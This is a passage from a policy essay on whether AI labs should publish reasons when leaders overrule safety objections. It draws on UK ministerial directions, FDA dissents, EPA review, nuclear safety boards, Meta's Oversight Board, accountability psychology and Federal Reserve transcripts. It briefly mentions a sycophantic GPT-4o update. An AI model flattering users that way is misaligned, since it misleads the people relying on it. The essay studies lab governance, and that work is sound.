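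Even so, officials may ask for directions too rarely. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could damage their careers. No official had sought a direction over the National Programme for IT in the NHS, a health-records project that ran from 2002 to 2011, despite clear concerns about its value for money. The auditors accepted that the threat of a direction could prevent bad decisions in private, but they could not tell how often it did. The government published no directions between 2011 and 2014, possibly because ministers were dropping plans that their officials opposed, or because officials had stopped asking.

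A large number of ministerial directions doesn't prove that officials are standing up to ministers. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 105 directions in Northern Ireland between 1998 and October 2022, compared with 82 at Westminster, five in Scotland and one in Wales. It could not explain the gap and recommended that officials investigate it. It observed that requesting a direction can be a sign of strength, or of a cautious official wanting someone else to take the blame. In Northern Ireland, the official also needs a second approval, usually from the finance minister, before acting on a direction.

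Northern Ireland's Public Accounts Committee found no improper directions during the 2017–2022 term, but when the auditors reported, no committee had examined the 14 most recent ones. The devolved government had collapsed in February 2022, and no new committee could form after the Assembly dissolved that March for elections. Durrant is also concerned about scrutiny in London, where a large number of directions could mean less attention for each one.

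Some ministerial directions stay secret for a time. An official who wants to keep one confidential must send the papers, with reasons for the secrecy, to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the relevant departmental committee, according to a Treasury answer carried by Parallel Parliament. The public may not learn that the direction exists. In Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026), a Treasury minister declined to tell an MP whether the government had issued any confidential directions since July 2024. But the two chairs, who are outside the department, still receive the reasons, which makes this a useful model for a lab that cannot safely publish the details of a dangerous capability.

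### The Rwanda letters

In April 2022 Home Secretary Priti Patel planned to send some UK asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would process their claims and take legal responsibility for them. She hoped this would deter others from crossing the English Channel in small boats. Her permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, objected on 13 April. In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)* (2022), he accepted that the policy was regular, proper and feasible. But he could not confirm that it was value for money, because that depended on a deterrent effect, and he did not believe anyone could get sufficient evidence of one. He said the policy might still work, and that Patel was entitled to go ahead on her own judgement.

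Patel (2022) replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*, conceding that the government could not accurately model the policy's effect in advance. She argued that waiting was costly too. The asylum system cost more than £1.5 billion a year, the government was spending over £4.7 million a day on hotels for migrants, and officials expected more crossings that summer. In her view, the lack of modelling was inevitable, and it would be "imprudent" to delay the policy because of it.

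Her letter answers the objection, unlike the reply that OpenAI's executives reportedly gave to the warning about monitoring. She identifies the missing evidence and explains why she would not wait for it. She gives less support for other claims, writing that there were "credible invest-to-save arguments in the long term" without setting any out, and naming Denmark, Greece and Australia as successful examples without giving their results.

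The letters came too late to affect the decision. The two governments had made the agreement on 13 April, and the Home Office published the exchange three days later, on the Saturday of the Easter weekend. Green (2022) argues in *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies* that the direction meant the department's most senior official was concerned enough to want Patel to take responsibility for the decision, but not that the policy was wrong or unlawful.

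Neither letter put a figure on what Rycroft called the policy's "high cost", although the government paid Rwanda £140 million that month. Two parliamentary committees later complained about the lack of information on spending, which led to an official audit (EIN, *New reports details how Rwanda scheme will cost well over £500 million*). The National Audit Office's *The costs of the UK-Rwanda Partnership* (2024) put the fixed commitment at £370 million. The UK would also owe £20,000 for each person relocated, up to £150,874 per person for processing and support, and another £120 million once it had relocated 300 people.

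By then Rycroft (2023) had told the committees that the 2022 direction covered all the payments to Rwanda, including £50 million due in 2024–25. One exchange of letters that gave no total had become the authority for years of spending. A lab could similarly publish an explanation for a limited release and keep relying on it as the model reached more users and gained new abilities.

Rycroft had not raised the problem that first stopped the scheme. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held in *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023) that the policy was unlawful because Rwanda was not a safe country for the people sent there. Rycroft's view of the law had not been unreasonable, since a lower court had found the policy lawful in principle. But his published objection was about money, and a reader who relied on it alone would have missed the greater weakness.

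Parliament responded with a law that declared Rwanda safe, and in 2024 a new government abandoned the scheme. The Home Office (2024) reported that four volunteers and no asylum seekers had gone to Rwanda in more than two years. It had paid Rwanda £290 million and spent £715 million in total, including the costs of a related migration law. Green reported in *The end of the failed Rwanda asylum scheme* (June 2026) that the UK had won an arbitration over further payments Rwanda believed it was owed. Rycroft had been right that the evidence was insufficient, but the government never tested whether regular removals would deter anyone.

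### Disagreements inside the FDA

Disputes within the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more closely resemble an AI lab's technical disputes. Physicians, statisticians and other scientists review a company's application to sell a medicine, and their superiors can overrule them. Since 2007, federal law has required the agency to publish its documents on new drugs it approves. The deadline is 30 days after approval, according to TechTarget.

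The law requires the published package to include a summary review that describes disagreements within the review team, how the agency resolved them, and why anyone refused to concur. A director who disagrees with this summary must write a separate review. Once a scientific review is final, nobody may alter it, including managers and its author. The package names only employees who consent to being named.

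Such disagreements are fairly routine. TechTarget describes a study that found 155 of them in approval packages. Of these, 18 were among reviewers in the same discipline, and 137 were between disciplines or involved the agency's leadership. Some were about narrow matters such as the wording of a label, but others were about whether the drug worked.

The best-known case is eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 patients. The company compared their walking with that of untreated boys in earlier records, a weak method because the groups may have differed in care and motivation. In a later trial, average dystrophin in patients' muscles rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal after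 48 weeks.

FDA reviewers opposed approving eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal disease, and a panel of outside advisers voted narrowly against it. In July 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them and chose accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit while it runs another trial to confirm that benefit. She argued that even a small rise in the protein dystrophin might help patients. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo" and appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and in September the agency approved eteplirsen and published documents from the dispute.

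Outsiders could see that the two sides disagreed less about how much dystrophin had appeared than about whether such a small amount could help patients. They could also read a report by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, who had led an internal review of the appeal. It recorded Woodcock's concern that Sarepta would lack the money to keep developing eteplirsen and similar drugs if the FDA turned eteplirsen down. Woodcock might have left this concern out of a shorter public explanation written alone, but her critics had contributed to the file.

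Within weeks of the approval, the insurer Anthem declined to cover eteplirsen because nobody had established a clinical benefit, which the FDA's own label also acknowledged. European regulators refused to authorise the drug in 2018. Sarepta missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for results from a confirmatory trial. The disclosure therefore let outsiders see clearly what remained unproven, but it did not speed up the collection of the missing evidence.

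In June 2024 the agency again overruled its staff over a Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, a gene therapy called Elevidys that gives muscle cells instructions for making a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA had approved it a year earlier for boys aged four and five who could walk, and Sarepta wanted to sell it to older patients too. But a trial of 125 boys had missed its main goal. After a year, treated boys scored 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

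Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, was persuaded by secondary results, such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor. His reviewers and two senior officials thought these results could not make up for the trial's failure on its main test. Marks granted full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not, although the evidence for the second group was weaker. The FDA published his memo along with his colleagues' objections.

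In March and June 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenage patients, neither of whom could walk, had died of acute liver failure after treatment. In July the company briefly stopped all US shipments at the FDA's request. In November the agency gave the treatment its most serious warning and limited its approval to patients who can walk. The staff had objected mainly that the benefit was unproven, so the deaths did not confirm a prediction they had made. But patients have less reason to accept a serious risk when the benefit is doubtful, and a year before the agency intervened, the published reviews had shown where it was most doubtful.

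The FDA's practice has two limits that are relevant to AI labs. The law requires these packages only after approval, so they don't cover drugs that managers rejected against their reviewers' advice. The format can also hide disagreement. In 2019 the agency began replacing separate reviews from each discipline with a single integrated document, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued over the change. A joint document may be easier to read, but reviewers who have to agree on its wording may soften a sharp dissent before the public sees it.

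The FDA was also judging someone else's product, so it would not have lost sales if Woodcock or Marks had turned Sarepta down. Lab executives would be writing about their own product and would have more to lose from an unflattering file, so a rule against altering a finished review would matter even more in a lab.

### Science advisers and air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must explain itself to a court as well as to the public. It sets national limits on common air pollutants, and the Clean Air Act gives it an independent panel of advisers, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. If a proposed or final limit differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendations, the agency must publish its reasons alongside the limit. Unlike a UK permanent secretary, the committee does not have to request this explanation.

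In 2006 EPA reviewed its limits on fine particles, which come from engines, power plants and other sources and can lodge deep in the lungs. Its scientific advisory committee recommended lowering the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14. EPA tightened the separate daily limit but kept the annual limit at 15, and states and environmental groups sued.

In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), a federal appeals court sent the annual limit back to EPA. The court found that EPA had not adequately explained why 15 would protect people from shorter periods of high pollution, or why it had discounted studies of harm to children's lungs. The court did not set a new limit, and the old one stayed in force while EPA reconsidered. EPA lowered it to 12 in December 2012.

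The court's decision probably contributed to that result, but so did newer research and a change of president. The limit stayed in force for almost four years after the ruling, even though the court had found it inadequately explained. Sending a decision back to an AI lab for a better explanation would similarly do little good if the model stayed on the market, and the company might have replaced the model by the time the explanation arrived.

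EPA has also won in court after rejecting its advisers' recommendation. In 2008 it set an ozone limit of 0.075 parts per million, although its advisory committee had unanimously recommended between 0.060 and 0.070. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the same appeals court upheld the health-based limit. The committee had not made clear whether its range rested on science alone or also on a judgment about how cautious the government should be. EPA would have had to give scientific reasons for rejecting a scientific conclusion, but it had more freedom to be less cautious than its advisers.

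Internal safety objections at a lab will often combine a factual claim with a judgment about acceptable risk. A reviewer may believe that a model can help an amateur make a weapon, and the company should answer that claim with test results. The same reviewer may consider a 2% chance of this unacceptable, and an executive can accept the estimate but disagree that the risk is too high. If the reviewer writes the two points separately, the company cannot easily answer one and appear to have answered both.

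### Nuclear safety

The US Department of Energy runs the country's nuclear weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the department on protecting workers and neighbours. The Board cannot give the department orders, but when it issues a formal recommendation, the energy secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and the department publishes the reply. If the secretary rejects the recommendation and the Board reaffirms it, the secretary must make a final decision and send the reasons to Congress.

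The Board has issued about sixty recommendations since 1990, and secretaries have accepted most of them at least in part. But in 2019, Rick Perry rejected one about the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the department handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The Board feared that a fire or an earthquake could expose workers to dangerous doses. Perry replied that the measures already in place or under way were adequate. Anyone could then compare the Board's list of hazards with the department's list of measures.

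The chance to reaffirm an objection is the most useful feature for a lab to copy. Whoever first replies to an objection may misunderstand it or answer an easier version, and a second round lets the objectors point this out before the matter closes. A second round also takes time, and a lab employee is less able to insist on one than the Board, which is independent and has its own staff.

Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, can file a differing professional opinion when they disagree with an established agency position. A panel of uninvolved colleagues studies the case, and a senior manager rules on it and explains why. The employee can appeal. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome and can release the full file if the employee agrees.

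In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed such an opinion. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner proved they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The Associated Press obtained the opinion and reported on it in August 2014, while the case was still open. The next month the NRC rejected Peck's appeal and released the file, including the panel's reasons for considering the plant safe.

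The public therefore first heard of Peck's objection from a leak, much as it has heard of disputes at OpenAI. But the NRC published a reasoned answer within weeks because it already had a panel report and a decision. Such a procedure can be useful even when it doesn't prevent a leak. In staff surveys for the NRC's inspector general, however, many employees have doubted that the agency's procedures for differing views are effective.

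### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to answer recommendations from outside experts, though no law requires it to. Its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta funds through a separate trust, has reviewed the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up since 2020. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse, but the company has promised to respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days.

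Meta states in its replies whether it will follow a recommendation fully, partly or not at all. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations by 2025. That is a high share for advice a company can reject, but it includes promises as well as finished work. The Board may also avoid recommending things it knows Meta will refuse.

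One refusal concerned Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, who threatened his political opponents with violence in a video in January 2023. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it on Facebook. In June the Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. It explained that a suspension outside its usual enforcement system would be inconsistent with its policies, including its rules on public figures during civil unrest.

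Readers could compare this reason with the Board's argument that those rules were too narrow for a leader who used social media to intimidate opponents. But they could not tell whether Meta had also considered its business in Cambodia, where the Board's decision had angered the government. Meta's reply contained only what the company chose to write. The FDA's file on eteplirsen revealed more because it included internal accounts of the decision-maker's discussions.

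Meta also doesn't have to reply if no one has asked the Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech. In April the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without saying publicly whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The decision was among Meta's most important content decisions since it created the Board. An AI lab that had to answer only formal objections could similarly make its biggest decisions before its safety committee had a chance to object.

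### Whether the decisions were better

None of these rules has stopped an organisation from acting. The FDA still approves drugs over its reviewers' objections, and British ministers issued more directions than ever in the year they were most rushed. The organisations could also protect some secrets, even though energy secretaries were writing about nuclear weapons sites and the FDA about companies' confidential data. An AI lab could probably produce a similar record.

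Showing that the duty improved the decisions is much harder. That would require knowing what Patel or Marks would have done if their reasons had stayed private. Most of the rule's benefit may also be invisible, because an executive who dreads writing the explanation can accept the objection instead, leaving no override to publish. The cases that do become public involve people who were willing to defend their choice, so a bad record among them would not prove that the rule had failed. A good record could mean that leaders override their experts only when they have strong reasons. The Rwanda scheme, eteplirsen and Elevidys are also famous because they were controversial, so they cannot show how published overrides usually turn out.

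## Does having to give reasons make people decide better?

Nobody can rerun the Rwanda decision with the letters kept private, but psychologists can make a similar comparison on a smaller scale. They give many people the same problem and tell a random half that they will have to explain their answer. The people who had to explain did better in some of these experiments and the same or worse in others. What counts as "better" also varies between experiments. It can be a more accurate forecast, or a prison sentence that ignores an irrelevant fact.

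### Why explaining might help

People who expect criticism may look for the weak points in a decision before anyone else finds them. Writing can also expose a bad argument. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they try to draft the reasons for a result and cannot make them coherent. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) collects accounts of judges who then changed their rationale or even the result.

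The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that people who give a reason also make a provisional commitment about later cases, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a lab says it launched a model because a competitor's model was just as dangerous, it accepts that a competitor's recklessness is a good enough reason to launch, and it will have to explain itself if it rejects that reason next time. An executive who foresees this may look for a reason the company is willing to follow in later cases. Schauer also warned that people who know little about future cases may commit themselves to a principle they later regret.

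Sceptics think having to give reasons affects decisions much less. About a century ago, the legal realists argued that judges decide first and find their reasons afterwards (recounted in Stiglitz 2021, *Empty Reasons?*). On a strong version of this view, people can justify almost anything to themselves, so having to explain a decision hardly limits it.

Stiglitz tested this in an earlier experiment in which people chose how much money to share with a partner. They shared more if they had to explain their choice, particularly if they expected someone to review the explanation. US contracting officials also opened more contracts to competition when they otherwise had to publish a justification, according to the final version of his study, Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*

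### When an audience makes people think

In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whichever side's evidence came first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people this only after they had read the evidence made no difference, probably because their first impression had already shaped how they read the rest.

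In their 1999 review, "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability", Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The other conditions are that the audience is reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people decide than with which option they choose, and that people accept its reason for asking as legitimate.

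Unless these conditions hold, people can often satisfy an audience without thinking harder. If they know what it wants, they can agree with it, a tendency Tetlock described in an interview with Beck (2017). *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* found a related problem in a hiring experiment. People choosing job applicants did not discriminate against women or African Americans when they had to answer for ignoring race and sex. When they instead had to answer for taking race and sex into account, they still avoided that discrimination but became biased against white men.

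People who have already committed to a position tend to defend it. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial political questions. Those who expected to explain themselves to someone whose opinions they didn't know considered more arguments on both sides, but only if they had not yet stated a position. People who had stated one mostly thought of reasons why they were right and critics were wrong.

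*Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of jury procedures, reviews evidence that people who favour one verdict start to read ambiguous evidence as support for it. The facts then seem to support the verdict more strongly than they did at first. Someone who writes down their reasons at that stage may sincerely believe them, but the reasons no longer provide an independent check on the decision.

Lerner and Tetlock found that extra effort does not help people who lack the necessary knowledge, and that it can lead them to give weight to irrelevant details or pick the option that is easiest to defend. In a 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people decided whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some. They were more willing to accept the harm if the drug was already on the market, and having to justify the decision increased this difference. A duty to give reasons might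 similarly make AI labs more reluctant to release new models without making them any more willing to withdraw old ones. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how dangerous the new models are.

### Judges who write before they decide

Liu's experiments with Chinese judges come closest to testing a formal duty to give reasons. In one case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before deciding, 24 awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided before writing theirs.

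Both groups had to give reasons, so the difference came from the order. Liu considers full compensation the more law-abiding result, but a reader who thinks judges should take hardship into account might prefer the other group's decisions.

In a second set of experiments, Liu had 145 judges in Zhejiang province read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter. Half also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which had no bearing on that question. The table gives the average sentences in years.

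| What the judges did | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited at least a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first cut the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters. But each group had only about 25 judges, and the reduction was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (64% versus 72%), which Liu takes as a sign that they had begun to question their first reaction. In a separate theft case, the law required a longer sentence for a repeat offender, and judges added about a year whether or not they wrote first, so writing did not make them ignore relevant facts.

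The one-minute wait reduced the difference in sentences about as much as writing did. The benefit may therefore come mostly from slowing down, which a lab could do without publishing anything. Liu also tested publicity by telling some judges that other people would see their decisions and reasoning. This had no detectable effect on about fifty judges. The test was weak because the judges stayed anonymous and had no reputation at stake, but the experiments still provide no evidence that publication adds to the benefit of writing.

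Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, had judges delegate the writing of their reasons, as many judges do to their clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their biases. A chief executive who makes a decision and then asks lawyers to draft the explanation is in much the same position.

*Diverging Decisions?* reports a newer but less informative comparison. In its first experiment, 267 mock jurors read about a maid whose employer had wrongly suggested that she stole jewellery. The researchers expected jurors who gave reasons before their verdict to show less racial bias. They found no racial bias in any group, so the experiment couldn't show whether giving reasons reduces it. In addition, 44% of the jurors failed a question about the maid's race.

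The form of the question made a larger difference. Jurors who answered four specific factual questions were much less likely to find for the maid than those who gave an overall verdict, with or without reasons. Katz also found in *Reducing Sympathy Bias* that narrower questions can help. He asked people, for example, whether leaving out containers of drinking water counted as littering, and varied whether the water was for hikers or drug smugglers. Sympathy affected their answers less when he told them to follow the law's plain meaning than when he told them to consider its purpose or good policy. Lab executives would probably find it harder to skew their answer to "Was monitoring running during every test?" than to "Was the release responsible?"

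### Reasons that omit the real cause

Even professionals who write careful reasons may leave out what influenced them. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant changed the share of judges who upheld the conviction by up to 45 percentage points, while a precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed law and policy but not those facts. As Liu points out, they wrote the reasons after reaching a verdict.

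Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges can justify a biased result in several ways, such as interpreting a vague standard or a disputed fact to fit it. Judges' stated reasons can also leave out something that influenced them. In *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021), precedents influenced judges who were not allowed to cite them and rarely mentioned them.

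This kind of bias is not universal. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy. But when bias exists, a reader usually cannot find it in the reasons alone. Executives who feel pressure from a competitor's launch could write a sincere account of their test results without mentioning the competitor.

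### When explaining makes a choice worse

In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55). The average correlation was 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had based their ratings on whatever was easiest to put into words. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons chose college courses that matched expert opinion less well.

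Liu doubts that this applies to judges, because deciding a case, unlike tasting jam, is an analytical task. But some parts of a judge's work are less analytical. *Within the Sound of Silence* argues that putting reasons into words may distort judgments about whether a witness is credible.

A decision to release a model also combines measured results with testers' intuitions. An OpenAI executive who had to defend the launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in writing would have found it easier to cite the favourable numbers than the testers' feeling that something was off. A duty to give reasons could therefore make it easier to overrule testers who sense a problem before they can describe it. Executives who knew about this risk could treat a vague warning as a reason for more tests, even if the tester couldn't yet justify it.

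### Answering for the reasoning or the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, which means answering for how you made a decision, from outcome accountability, which means answering for how it turned out. A duty to publish reasons is mainly process accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates tested both kinds by asking people to predict other people's attitudes. Those who had to explain their method made better use of the information they had, while those who answered only for accuracy made more erratic judgments. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without telling the player how to hit.

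Other experiments also favoured process accountability. This makes intuitive sense, because people who fear blame for a bad result may keep investing in a failing plan to prove they were right to start it. If they are judged on how they decide instead, they can change course without admitting failure. A lab that has spent heavily on training a model could be similarly tempted to continue.

Any advantage of making people answer for their reasoning rather than their results may not last. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more of Ukraine by January 2015. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better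 than the rest, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning. The gap between those two groups grew over time, perhaps because forecasters who answered for accuracy were freer to drop methods that were not working.

Chang and colleagues also found that forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters. Published reasons could help other labs and regulators even if writing them didn't improve the executives' own decisions.

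Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no clear overall difference between holding people accountable for outcomes and holding them accountable for process. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple ones, by nearly a full standard deviation. Neither average is very reliable, because results differed greatly even among tasks of similar complexity. The complexity ratings are also debatable, since the reviewers rated inventing ideas for a new product as the simplest task. One table gives two experiments the same sample sizes, probably by mistake.

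Chang's doctoral thesis, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made them worse. Decisions about releasing powerful AI models can be both highly random and politically charged.

### Does court review meet the conditions?

The law professor Mark Seidenfeld applied this psychology to US agencies in *Cognitive Loafing, Social Conformity, and Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2002). He argued that hard-look review creates many of the conditions under which accountability helps. Agency staff know from the start that a court may examine their reasoning, but they don't know which judges will hear the case, so they can't simply write what those judges want to hear. The judges ask how the agency reached its decision, and nobody seriously disputes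 their right to ask. He has also argued that these benefits would not justify court review if another kind of oversight could produce them with fewer drawbacks.

The airbag and census cases don't fit his argument well. NHTSA could expect a lawsuit when it dropped its passive-restraint requirement, but it compared the options properly only after it had lost in court. Commerce Department officials could also expect a challenge to the citizenship question, but they gave a pretext for it, much as Tetlock's experiments suggest people do when they have already made up their minds.

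These two cases cannot show how often review fails, because agencies that think carefully are less likely to lose in the Supreme Court. But review also meets Lerner and Tetlock's conditions less fully in practice than it first appears to. Agency leaders have often backed a rule in public before the agency answers the comments on it. Judges are generalists, so they may not be the well-informed audience the conditions require.

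Seidenfeld's later article, *The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, describes the reasons that courts review as justifications for a decision, not the motives behind it. Officials may therefore have political motives, as long as the justification holds up without them. This suggests that review has a more modest benefit, which is to rule out choices that officials can't make a good case for, even though it may not change how they think.

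*Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) proposes letting agencies defend their rules with reasons they think of later. It argues that the current ban on doing so wastes time and produces impenetrable explanations. The psychological research gives one reason to keep the ban, which is that officials who can supply their reasons later have less cause to look for problems while they can still change course. That argument is much weaker if officials have made up their minds before they write their reasons down.

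### Would it work on an AI lab's leaders?

A law could easily require a lab to write its reasons before a release, but it could not ensure that the leaders were still undecided when they wrote them. By the time safety staff object, the company may have spent a great deal on the model and chosen a launch date. The OpenAI executives who received the warning about monitoring, for example, already had a release schedule to keep. In the experiments, people who were already committed mostly defended themselves. Leaders would be more likely to reconsider if they had to write earlier, for example by stating before the tests which results would make them delay the release.

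Leaders also know that safety critics want more testing and stronger safeguards, while investors and customers want the model released. A company could please its critics by delaying, which might prevent harm but could also hold back a safe model. It could also treat the critics as opponents and write a defence. An agency that does not know which judges it will face has less opportunity to do either.

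Answering a specific objection may help in a different way. In an experiment from 2000 that Liu describes, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's estimate. The experts relied less on that estimate if they first discussed reasons it might be wrong. Executives who had to restate a safety objection in its strongest form might also rely less on their first view. However, the car experts were questioning a stranger's estimate, which they had no reason to defend.

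Few members of the public know enough to judge a lab's reasons, especially after the lab has redacted the details. Its own technical staff know more, but they depend on its leaders for their jobs. An outside evaluator or regulator with access to the full version would fit Lerner and Tetlock's description better. Executives who regard their public critics as hostile might also see such a reviewer as more legitimate, which matters because people who resent being asked for an explanation tend to put less thought into it.

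It would be hard to hold leaders accountable for outcomes when the risks are largest. The forecasters in the tournament could learn from dozens of questions settled within months. A lab makes only a few major releases a year, and a release that causes no catastrophe is little evidence of whether the chance of one was 1% or 0.01%. Smaller predictions, such as how often users will get past a safeguard, are easier to check. If leaders included such predictions in their published reasons, they would have to answer for the result as well as the reasoning. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by recording when its justification for a model's risks would stop holding.

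The effect of timing probably carries over to executives. It has appeared among volunteers in psychology experiments and among working judges, and running a company seems unlikely to stop people from defending a choice they have already made. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Liu's judges may have disliked a corrupt official, but unlike executives who own shares, they had no money at stake in the decision. Participants in Stiglitz's sharing game did, but only small sums.

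Most of the participants also decided alone, in less than an hour, and wrote their own reasons. At a lab, testers, a safety committee, lawyers and executives may all contribute to the decision or the explanation, and the same people will write another explanation for the next model. With practice they could become more careful, or they could learn which explanations cause the least trouble. To find out, researchers would need to follow executives over many decisions where agreeing with an objector costs the company money, and nobody appears to have done so.

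## Would publication silence the people who object?

If a company has to publish a reply to a written safety objection, the easiest way to avoid replying is to keep the objection from being written. A manager who sees a draft memo recommending delay can ask its author to talk it over instead, or to describe the problem as something for future work. Employees may also tone down a memo or never write it, without being asked, because they expect it to embarrass the chief executive. The lab could then release the same model with fewer objections on record, and its leaders would know less about its risks than they do now.

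The duty to publish could also give objectors more leverage. OpenAI's executives could answer a warning about monitoring with a remark about the schedule because nobody outside the company was going to read their answer. If they had needed to defend a refusal in public, switching on the monitoring might have seemed easier. British officials may have similar leverage when they threaten to ask for a ministerial direction. FDA reviewers still disagree in writing even though their reviews are published, but nobody knows how often they would have disagreed if the files had stayed private.

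The US central bank is a better comparison, because staff recorded its private discussions before and after participants learned that outsiders would read them.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its seven governors and 12 regional bank presidents all join the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland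 pronouncements".

Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee disagree much more often than their votes show. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. By her corrected figures, voting members spoke against Chair Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time, and non-voting members did so 19.3% of the time. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes this public unity to the chair's unusual power over the committee. A lab's chief executive probably has similar power.

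*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used transcripts of 72 meetings from those years to compare spoken dissent before and after the discovery. Members disagreed with Greenspan less often once they knew the public would eventually read their words. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported this decline for both interest rates and the committee's signal about future policy.

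*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found a similar drop in a much larger sample of 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Governors recommended a different rate from the chair 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, they did so about 10 percentage points less often, controlling for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds.

In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of some other change can look like the effect of publication. The economy was calmer in the late 1990s, so members had less to argue about. Formal dissent among governors had also fallen sharply before anyone knew about the transcripts. Lacker (2024) notes in *Governance and Diversity* that governors cast 63 dissenting votes in the 1980s and only four between 1990 and early 2024.

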